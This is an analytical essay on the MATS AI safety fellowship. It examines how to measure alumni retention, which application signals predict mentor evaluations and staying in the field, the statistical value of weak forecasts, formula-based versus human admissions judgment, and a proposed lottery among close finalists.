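Retention rates are also hard to compare unless programs report how long ago their alumni finished. If a tenth of the remaining alumni left each year, 90% of a cohort would still be in the field after one year and 66% after four. A fast-growing program can therefore report a high overall rate because most of its alumni are recent. MATS's alumni count, for example, rose from 446 to 631 in under a year.

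People disagree most about whether a job at a frontier AI company counts as staying in AI safety research. One view is that a safety researcher there has obviously stayed, because they do much the same work as a researcher at a nonprofit and may have better models to do it on. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd says that researchers can do excellent work on how AI models function internally without access to the latest ones. But he thinks some other research needs more capable models, such as studies of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. He also argues that a company with a safer and nearly as capable product could make it easier for governments to demand the same level of safety from its rivals.

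Critics reply that these companies are creating the danger, and that their incentives push employees towards building more powerful systems. Kidd concedes much of this, calling the race between the companies reckless and saying that all safety work also helps make AI more powerful. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers intended it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots useful and drew money into the field.

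Whether to count safety staff at frontier companies as staying in the field is mostly a disagreement about whether their work does good, which a retention rate can't settle. For judging admissions signals, it seems best to record each person's employer and role separately, then report retention both with and without these staff. Fewer alumni work at frontier companies on other things; the LinkedIn study estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people.

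More alumni may work on capabilities than the 2024 survey suggested. Only one of its 72 respondents did, compared with 56 who worked on alignment. Someone at MATS has since written that its career data show eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that would put 10% in capabilities. Alumni in capabilities jobs may have been less willing to answer the survey, or more people may have moved into capabilities since.

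Whether a signal seems to predict retention could depend on how "staying" is defined. Frontier AI companies presumably hire many strong engineers, so engineering skill may predict retention if joining one counts as staying, or attrition if it counts as leaving.

### Signals of commitment

The table shows what MATS has published about the signals most likely to predict who stays.

| Signal | Compared with streams' rankings | Compared with mentor evaluations | Compared with retention |
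| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers' score for AI safety motivation | No published result | Only in combination with other inputs | No |
| Applicant's ranking of AI risks | AUC 0.646 | No | No |
| Number of kinds of earlier AI safety involvement | AUC 0.525 | No | No |
| Years of earlier involvement | AUC 0.597 | No | No |
| Having applied to MATS before | 15.2% ranked, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants | No | No |

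**Motivation.** MATS included the motivation score in its models of mentor evaluations for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, but doesn't report how much the score contributed on its own. A positive result would be hard to interpret anyway, because mission alignment is part of the evaluation.

Mentors' ratings of mission alignment might be a useful early sign of who will stay. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that mission alignment had the smallest weight of the four ratings in the main factor for cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. The differences are small, but they suggest that mentors partly distinguish commitment from ability. MATS could check whether fellows with low mission alignment ratings are more likely to leave. That would also help show whether it matters that fellows with high coding scores have lower mission alignment ratings.

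Motivation at the time of application may be a poor guide to who stays because it can change quickly. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes an account by Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind and a MATS mentor. As a student, he expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was weird and vague. He nearly took a job at a trading firm but did a year of AI safety internships instead, and after his first job in the field he felt almost certain to stay. A reviewer might have given him a low score for motivation before those internships. However, the article's examples all come from people who had stayed.

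In cohort 10.0, applicants ordered a list of AI risks by priority, and MATS scored from 0 to 100 how closely their order matched its own. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. MATS says the score adds little predictive value once applicants reach stream review, but its AUC among empirical applicants at that stage was still 0.612, about the same as for CodeSignal scores.

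The exercise may measure familiarity with the field more than commitment to it. An applicant who has taken a short course will know which risks AI safety researchers usually put first, while a committed newcomer may not. An experienced applicant may know the usual ranking but disagree with it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports a similar problem in hiring. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested whether candidates had attended the right events or knew the right vocabulary.

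**Earlier involvement.** The number of kinds of involvement barely predicted rankings. This is unsurprising, because three superficial activities count for more than one serious research project. The number of years involved was a somewhat better predictor, but MATS had a usable figure for only 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants. Its code discarded answers longer than 80 characters, which may have excluded some of the people with the most to describe. MATS suggests instead asking applicants what they built, published or contributed.

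Involvement may still predict staying, despite these weak results. Streams were looking for people who could do their research, but someone who has spent their evenings on AI safety for two years has shown some persistence, whether or not a stream selects them. The student fellowships at Yale and LSE compared admissions scores with later engagement and found mixed results, but taking part in a student group is very different from pursuing a career.

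**Applying again.** Reapplying after a rejection is a sign of commitment that takes more effort than writing that you care about AI safety. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* finds that returning applicants did much better in cohort 10.0. Its figures suggest that passing the early stages did not account for most of the gap, contrary to its conclusion. On the empirical track, returning applicants were 1.6 times as likely to reach stream review (49% compared with 31%). Once there, they were 1.8 times as likely to be on a ranked list (25.9% compared with 14.6%), although the two groups had almost the same average composite.

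So streams saw something in returning applicants that the composite didn't capture. It could be persistence, or progress since the last application. Mentors might also have already known some of these applicants. According to a comment on the LinkedIn study, an average of about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, which would be around 12 people. Mentors knowing these past participants could explain only part of the gap, since streams ranked 86 returning applicants. MATS recommends recording when returning applicants last applied and how far they got, which would help separate these explanations.

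**Stated influences and intentions.** In 2023, Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people about what had shaped their careers. A quarter listed a university group among their top four influences, and a fifth listed the careers organization 80,000 Hours. The survey covered people who were already working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so it can't show whether belonging to a university group predicts staying in the field. People who left might have named one just as often.

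During one ARENA course, participants' average confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them rose from 7.7 to 8.4 out of 10. An average can't show who will stay, but ARENA could follow up with the same people to see whether the less confident ones left the field more often.

### Who leaves science?

Studies of other early-career researchers haven't found a strong predictor of staying either. Prasad and colleagues found that early papers only weakly predicted which doctors would publish later. Brass and colleagues found that applications didn't predict which graduates would end up in research-oriented workplaces. Hall and colleagues tested seven signals and found that none was clearly associated with finishing a PhD.

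In the meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues, GRE Subject Tests predicted completion of a graduate degree better than the General Test or undergraduate grades did, perhaps because people who know a field well tend to have a lasting interest in it. If so, a test of what applicants know about AI safety might predict retention better than what they say about their motivation. Since applicants can learn a ranking of risks in an afternoon, the test would have to go deeper than that.

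These comparisons are loose because someone can leave academic science without leaving research. A fellow who leaves a PhD to join an AI safety nonprofit would count as a dropout in a study of degree completion but as a success for MATS.

### Leaving by choice and failing to find a job

Some people leave AI safety because they lose interest or prefer another career. Others want to stay but can't find a job or a grant. Retention figures combine the two groups, but a measure of motivation could predict only the first.

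Suppose 10 of 100 fellows decide to leave and another 10 want to stay but can't find a position, so retention is 80%. A perfect measure of who wants to stay would identify only half of the 20 leavers. It would rank a random stayer above a random leaver half the time and tie them the other half, giving an AUC of 0.75. Real measures of motivation are far from perfect, so their AUCs would be lower.

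There is good evidence that committed people struggle to find positions. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to do so. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. An employer reported 670 applications for one position, and another hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed qualified to advance. Most of the interviewees came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so they may have had more trouble than other applicants, and few of them resemble a typical MATS fellow.

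Kidd puts more emphasis on candidates' skills. He says that employers have money and want to hire, but fast-growing teams need people who can soon lead projects or manage others, and people who have retrained only moderately often fall short. The two accounts are compatible if employers disagree about who is good enough or are too cautious about hiring. But they have different implications for admissions. If Kidd is right, signals of research ability should predict retention, because better researchers get hired. If the main problem is slow and inconsistent hiring, much of the variation in who stays is due to luck.

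Funding is another obstacle that has little to do with motivation. MATS found that funding became more of an obstacle for fellows during its winter 2023–24 program, and that over 60% still saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus who founded the AI safety company Apollo Research, recalls in the Coefficient Giving article that a personal grant removed his worries about money and a stable career. An equally committed person without the grant might have taken another job.

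The fellowship itself also affects who finds work. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with providing professional connections and 21 with getting them a reference from their mentor. A fellow with a well-connected mentor may therefore be more likely to stay than an equally able and motivated fellow without one.

### How MATS could test the signals

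MATS would need to find out what nearly all of its alumni are doing now, because a survey that only some of them answer can hide a signal that predicts who stays. For example, suppose 80 of 100 highly motivated fellows stay, compared with 60 of 100 less motivated ones. Among the highly motivated, 60% of those who stayed and 40% of those who left answer the survey. Among the less motivated, the rates are 50% and 10%. The survey would then show that 86% of highly motivated respondents stayed, compared with 88% of less motivated ones.

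| | Stayed and responded | Left and responded | Apparent retention | True retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly motivated | 48 | 8 | 86% | 80% |
| Less motivated | 30 | 4 | 88% | 60% |

The survey would make motivation look useless, even though motivation was associated with a 20-point difference in retention. MATS could avoid most of this problem by looking up every fellow a fixed time after the program, such as two years, and contacting those it can't find. Asking people who left whether they had looked for an AI safety job, and whether anyone had offered them one, would help separate those who chose to leave from those who couldn't get a job.

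Small samples would still be a problem. Reviewers' motivation scores cover just under 200 fellows in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. If about 80% of them stay, a comparison between the top and bottom halves by motivation score would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points, such as 88% compared with 72%. To have the same chance of detecting a 10-point difference, the comparison would need about 500 fellows, or roughly four cohorts.

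## How much can all the signals together improve selection?

A model that used most of what MATS had recorded about applicants accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in mentor evaluations, after allowing for chance, and for none of it in one cohort. But a program that admits one applicant in 18 can gain a lot from even a weak forecast.

### All the application features in one model

MATS fitted a separate regression for each of three cohorts, with the same inputs as in its models of publication. Only the regressions for 8.0 and 9.0 included reviewers' central scores. The table adjusts R² for the number of inputs:

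adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (fellows − 1) / (fellows − inputs − 1)

| Cohort | Fellows | Inputs | R² | Adjusted R² | Likely R² in a new cohort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | −0.01 | about 0 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

MATS gives only the unadjusted figures. The last column estimates how well the same weights would predict evaluations of new fellows. Its figures are even lower because of overfitting.

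Nine useless inputs would match the cohort 8.0 result by chance less than 1% of the time, and the cohort 9.0 result about 10% of the time. The cohort 8.0 result is stronger but less trustworthy, because reviewers may have scored that cohort after the program. Cohort 7.0 had no central scores, so its null result suggests that coding scores, degrees and résumé counts contribute little.

MATS's claim that application features explain less than 25% of the variation therefore holds in every cohort after the adjustment. MATS adds that much of a fellow's performance depends on what happens after they apply, such as how well they suit their mentor and project. That is plausible, but a low R² can't show it, because the unexplained variation also includes mentors' rating errors and anything in the applications that these inputs miss.

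### What a weak forecast is worth

The last column of the table is equivalent to correlations of about 0.4 for cohort 8.0 and 0.2 for 9.0. Suppose MATS admits the 120 highest scorers among 2,200 applicants on a signal that has one of these correlations with performance. If scores follow a bell curve, those 120 people average 2.02 standard deviations above the mean on the signal. Their average performance, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is then

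gain = correlation × 2.02

The chance that the higher-scored of two random applicants is the better performer is

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

| | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average performance of the 120 admitted | +0.40 SD | +0.81 SD |
| Chance that the higher-scored of two random applicants is better | 56% | 63% |
| How many of the 120 best performers get in | about 13 | about 24 |

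A lottery would admit six or seven of the 120 best applicants. With signals that correlate 0.4 with later success, the program would admit more than three times as many, but it would still turn away four fifths of the 120.

The signal can produce a large average gain and still rank pairs of applicants poorly because individual errors cancel out over 120 people but not within a pair. Two random applicants also tend to have fairly similar scores, while those admitted score far above average. A program that admitted a third of its applicants would gain only 0.44 standard deviations from the same signal.

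These gains are relative to choosing fellows at random, so they don't show how much a new signal would add to mentors' judgment. The correlations were also measured only among fellows, and could be higher among all applicants.

### Does the application composite work?

MATS tested how well the composite, its shortlisting score for empirical applicants in cohort 10.0, predicted whether at least one stream ranked an applicant. The AUC was 0.82 (0.79–0.86) among all 1,683 empirical applicants and 0.68 (0.63–0.72) among the 791 who reached stream review.

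The higher figure is nearly meaningless. MATS used the composite to decide whom streams could consider, and streams ranked none of the 892 applicants who did not reach them. Those 892 make up 58% of the people no stream ranked. Suppose the composite had been a random number, and MATS had shortlisted strictly by it. Ranked applicants would have outscored all 892, and they would have outscored the unranked people on the shortlist half the time:

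AUC = 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79

The 0.68 figure is better evidence that the composite reflects something streams want. It may fall short of 1 partly because streams want different things, and no single score can match all their preferences. MATS found that interpretability streams, which study how AI models work internally, favored mathematics and research skills. Control and oversight streams, which study how to supervise models that might misbehave, favored software engineering and soft skills.

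Other signals added little to the composite. The best addition MATS found was the first part of the research-taste test, which raised the AUC by 0.05, with an interval from just below zero to 0.10.

None of this shows that people with high composites do better research. The closest thing to an independent check is a five-hour research-engineering test set by Megastream, a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run together. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compares composite and test scores for the 87 applicants who completed the test. The rank correlation was +0.05 (interval −0.17 to +0.26).

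This is a weak check, although MATS calls it its cleanest external one. Megastream had picked these applicants from the roughly 600 it reviewed, so their composites probably varied much less than those of all applicants. If the composite had a correlation of 0.30 with test scores among all applicants, and its spread was half as large among test-takers, the correlation among test-takers would be about 0.16, which is well within the interval. The test also measures engineering, while the composite gives most weight to research skills. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that the composite is a strong measure of engineering ability, but it provides little evidence about research skills.

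### Would better selection show up in mentor evaluations?

Mentors' evaluations of MATS fellows averaged 7.20 in cohort 6.0, 7.34 in 7.0, 7.16 in 8.0 and 7.52 in 9.0, the first cohort with partly central review. MATS calls these averages remarkably stable and concludes that the applicant pool probably limits fellows' quality more than the selection process does.

However, cohort 9.0 has the highest average, about 0.3 points above the average for the other three combined. If each evaluation were independent, chance would produce a difference that large only 2% or 3% of the time. The evaluations aren't fully independent, because some mentors rate several fellows. One good cohort could also have many causes. Even so, these data are poor evidence that central review made no difference.

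A worthwhile improvement could also be too small to detect reliably. Raising a signal's correlation with evaluations from 0.3 to 0.4 would raise the average evaluation by about 0.2 points at MATS's level of selectivity. Comparing two cohorts of 95 fellows would detect a change that small only about 30% of the time.

Mentors' ratings could hide even a large improvement in fellows' ability, because mentors may grade fellows against others they know. Suppose a mentor gives 7 to a typical fellow and 9 to an outstanding one. If every fellow became more capable, the mentor would expect more of a typical fellow, and the average rating would stay near 7. Changes in who the mentors are could also hide an improvement or make one appear where there was none.

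To get around this, MATS could remove names and dates from research by several cohorts, mix it together and have the same people grade it all by one standard. The graders would need to allow for better AI tools, which may have made recent work look stronger.

### Can applications identify the bottom but not rank the top?

MATS mentors evaluate only fellows, nearly all of whom were strong applicants. Within this group, the signals seem to rank people modestly well, but the regressions contain almost no information about applicants near the bottom. MATS's evidence on performance therefore doesn't establish its claim that applications can identify people unlikely to succeed but that ranking the top fifth is mostly guesswork.

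With a correlation of 0.4, the lowest-scoring fifth of MATS's 2,200 applicants would contain only four or five of the 120 best performers, so MATS could reject all 440 people and lose few of the best. But about 27% of those rejected would do better than the average applicant, so a low score doesn't reliably predict failure.

If two applicants are both in the top fifth, the one with the higher score would be the better one only about 56% of the time. The figure is the same within the bottom fifth, so the signal is no worse at the top of the scale. Both figures are low because people with similar scores are hard to compare.

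Ranking applicants within the top fifth is still worthwhile. If MATS ignored scores within that group and picked 120 people at random, they would average 0.56 standard deviations above the typical applicant. Picking the 120 highest scorers would raise that average to 0.81. Even if each judgment is right only 56% of the time, the small advantage adds up over 120 selections. Ranking would not be worthwhile if performance levels off above some score, as it may for coding tests.

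MATS recommends automatically rejecting applicants whose composite score is below the 30th or 40th percentile of those at stream review, which it says would save time "without dropping anyone who had a real chance". But the table in MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that a floor at the 40th percentile would have removed 33 of the 130 people streams ranked. Streams ranked 19% of the bottom tenth by composite score, 7% of the second, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth, compared with 38% of the top tenth.

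The drop from 30% to 2% between neighboring tenths is far too large to be chance, and MATS doesn't explain it. Some of the low scorers reached stream review by another route, so they may have had strengths that the composite didn't measure. For example, MATS advanced 133 people on an LLM's recommendations, and streams ranked 22 of them (17%), close to the 19% for all empirical applicants at that stage. A strict minimum score would exclude people like these unless MATS kept the other routes open.

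MATS also reports that streams almost never ranked applicants the LLM had advised them to reject. This is weak support for a floor, because a stream ranks few of its applicants anyway. Streams also saw the recommendations before deciding, according to MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, so the advice may have influenced the rankings.

### Formula or judgment?

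A program that has several scores for each applicant can combine them with a fixed formula or have someone weigh them. Psychologists have compared the two approaches since the 1940s, and formulas usually predict at least as well as human judgment.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes Dawes's 1971 study of psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, which used faculty ratings of 111 students who entered between 1964 and 1967. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these faculty ratings. A formula fitted to test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38 among students not used to fit it. Weighting the three inputs equally gave a correlation of 0.48.

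The comparison with the committee is weaker than it looks. Dawes could use the committee's ratings for only 23 students, so the interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. The committee had also used its ratings to choose these students, which probably restricted the range of the ratings more than the range of the formula's scores.

Later reviews confirm the general pattern. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judgment on average in studies of health and behavior, and substantially better in 33–47% of the studies. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from hiring and education. The table shows the average correlations with each outcome.

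| Outcome | Formula | Judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

At MATS's selectivity, the gap for job performance would be worth about 0.3 standard deviations per fellow. But the gap almost disappears in the last row, which covers the outcomes closest to research: faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and degree completion. That row combines only three studies. One is Dawes's own, and in another, of 38 students, faculty judgment clearly beat the formula (0.74 against 0.54). None of the outcomes is research output, so the case for using formulas to choose researchers is only suggestive.

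Dawes argues that people are good at choosing what to look for and at scoring it, but bad at combining the scores. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall judgments of severity did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. Part of the problem is that an expert may weigh evidence inconsistently, giving extra weight to publications for one applicant and to an interview for the next. Kuncel and colleagues report that these changes in weighting rarely add enough insight to make up for the noise.

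This supports keeping human reviewers, whose central scores predicted evaluations better than automated résumé counts did, and combining their scores with a formula. MATS has too few fellows to fit the weights reliably. Dawes says fitted weights beat equal ones only with at least 15 to 20 people per input, and MATS's regressions had 6 to 11. In MATS's composite, equal weights predicted streams' rankings as well as the weights MATS had chosen (AUCs of 0.675 and 0.674). Fitted weights reached 0.710, but MATS tested them on the same applicants it had used to fit them. Equal weights make sense only for inputs that probably help, so a high CodeSignal score shouldn't count as much as a strong research record.

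A formula can't use information that nobody has scored, such as an interview showing that an applicant doesn't understand their own paper. A known formula may also be easier to game, especially if an LLM does the grading and applicants learn which phrases raise their scores. Mentors may also refuse to supervise people whom a formula picked.

Kuncel and colleagues suggest compromises that would meet most of these objections. Experts could start from the formula's score, make limited adjustments and write down their reasons. MATS could then check whether the fellows that mentors moved up the list did better than the formula predicted.

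### A lottery among close finalists

Near the cutoff, neither formulas nor mentors can distinguish well between applicants. If an applicant's ranking had a correlation of 0.4 with later performance, the applicant ranked 100th out of 2,200 would outperform the one ranked 150th only about 52% of the time. A program could admit the clearest cases and choose among applicants near the cutoff by lottery.

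Suppose MATS admitted the top 60 applicants by score and filled the other 60 places at random from the next 120. If the correlation between scores and performance were 0.4, average performance would be only about 0.02 standard deviations lower than if MATS admitted the top 120.

In return, MATS would learn how much the fellowship helps people. Only luck would separate the 60 winners from the 60 losers, so any later difference in publications or jobs that was too large to be chance would be due to the fellowship. With one cohort, MATS could reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points in the share who publish, and with three cohorts, about 15. A lottery would also spare reviewers from weighing tiny differences between applicants and stop them from breaking ties in favor of a famous university.

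The most serious objection to the lottery is that a few fellows may produce most of the impact, so a small fall in average performance could come with a large loss of impact. But in this example, the lottery would admit only about one fewer applicant from the top 1% of performers every four cohorts. The loss would be greater if scores predicted exceptional performance better than a correlation of 0.4 implies, and MATS has no good evidence on whether they do.

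Mentors object that they choose people for particular projects, and that two applicants with equal scores may not suit the same project equally well. MATS could hold a separate draw within each stream, among applicants the mentor says they would be equally happy to supervise. Many streams would have only two or three such applicants, so results would accumulate more slowly.

Some applicants would resent losing a place in a lottery, but luck may already play a large part in selection. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who got an offer after being rejected by eight of the nine streams they applied to and by the Astra and OpenAI fellowships. One case can't show whether that was luck or a good match with the ninth stream. MATS could have two mentors with similar projects rank the same applicants independently to measure how often they disagree. It could then limit the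 lottery to the range of scores where the mentors disagree.
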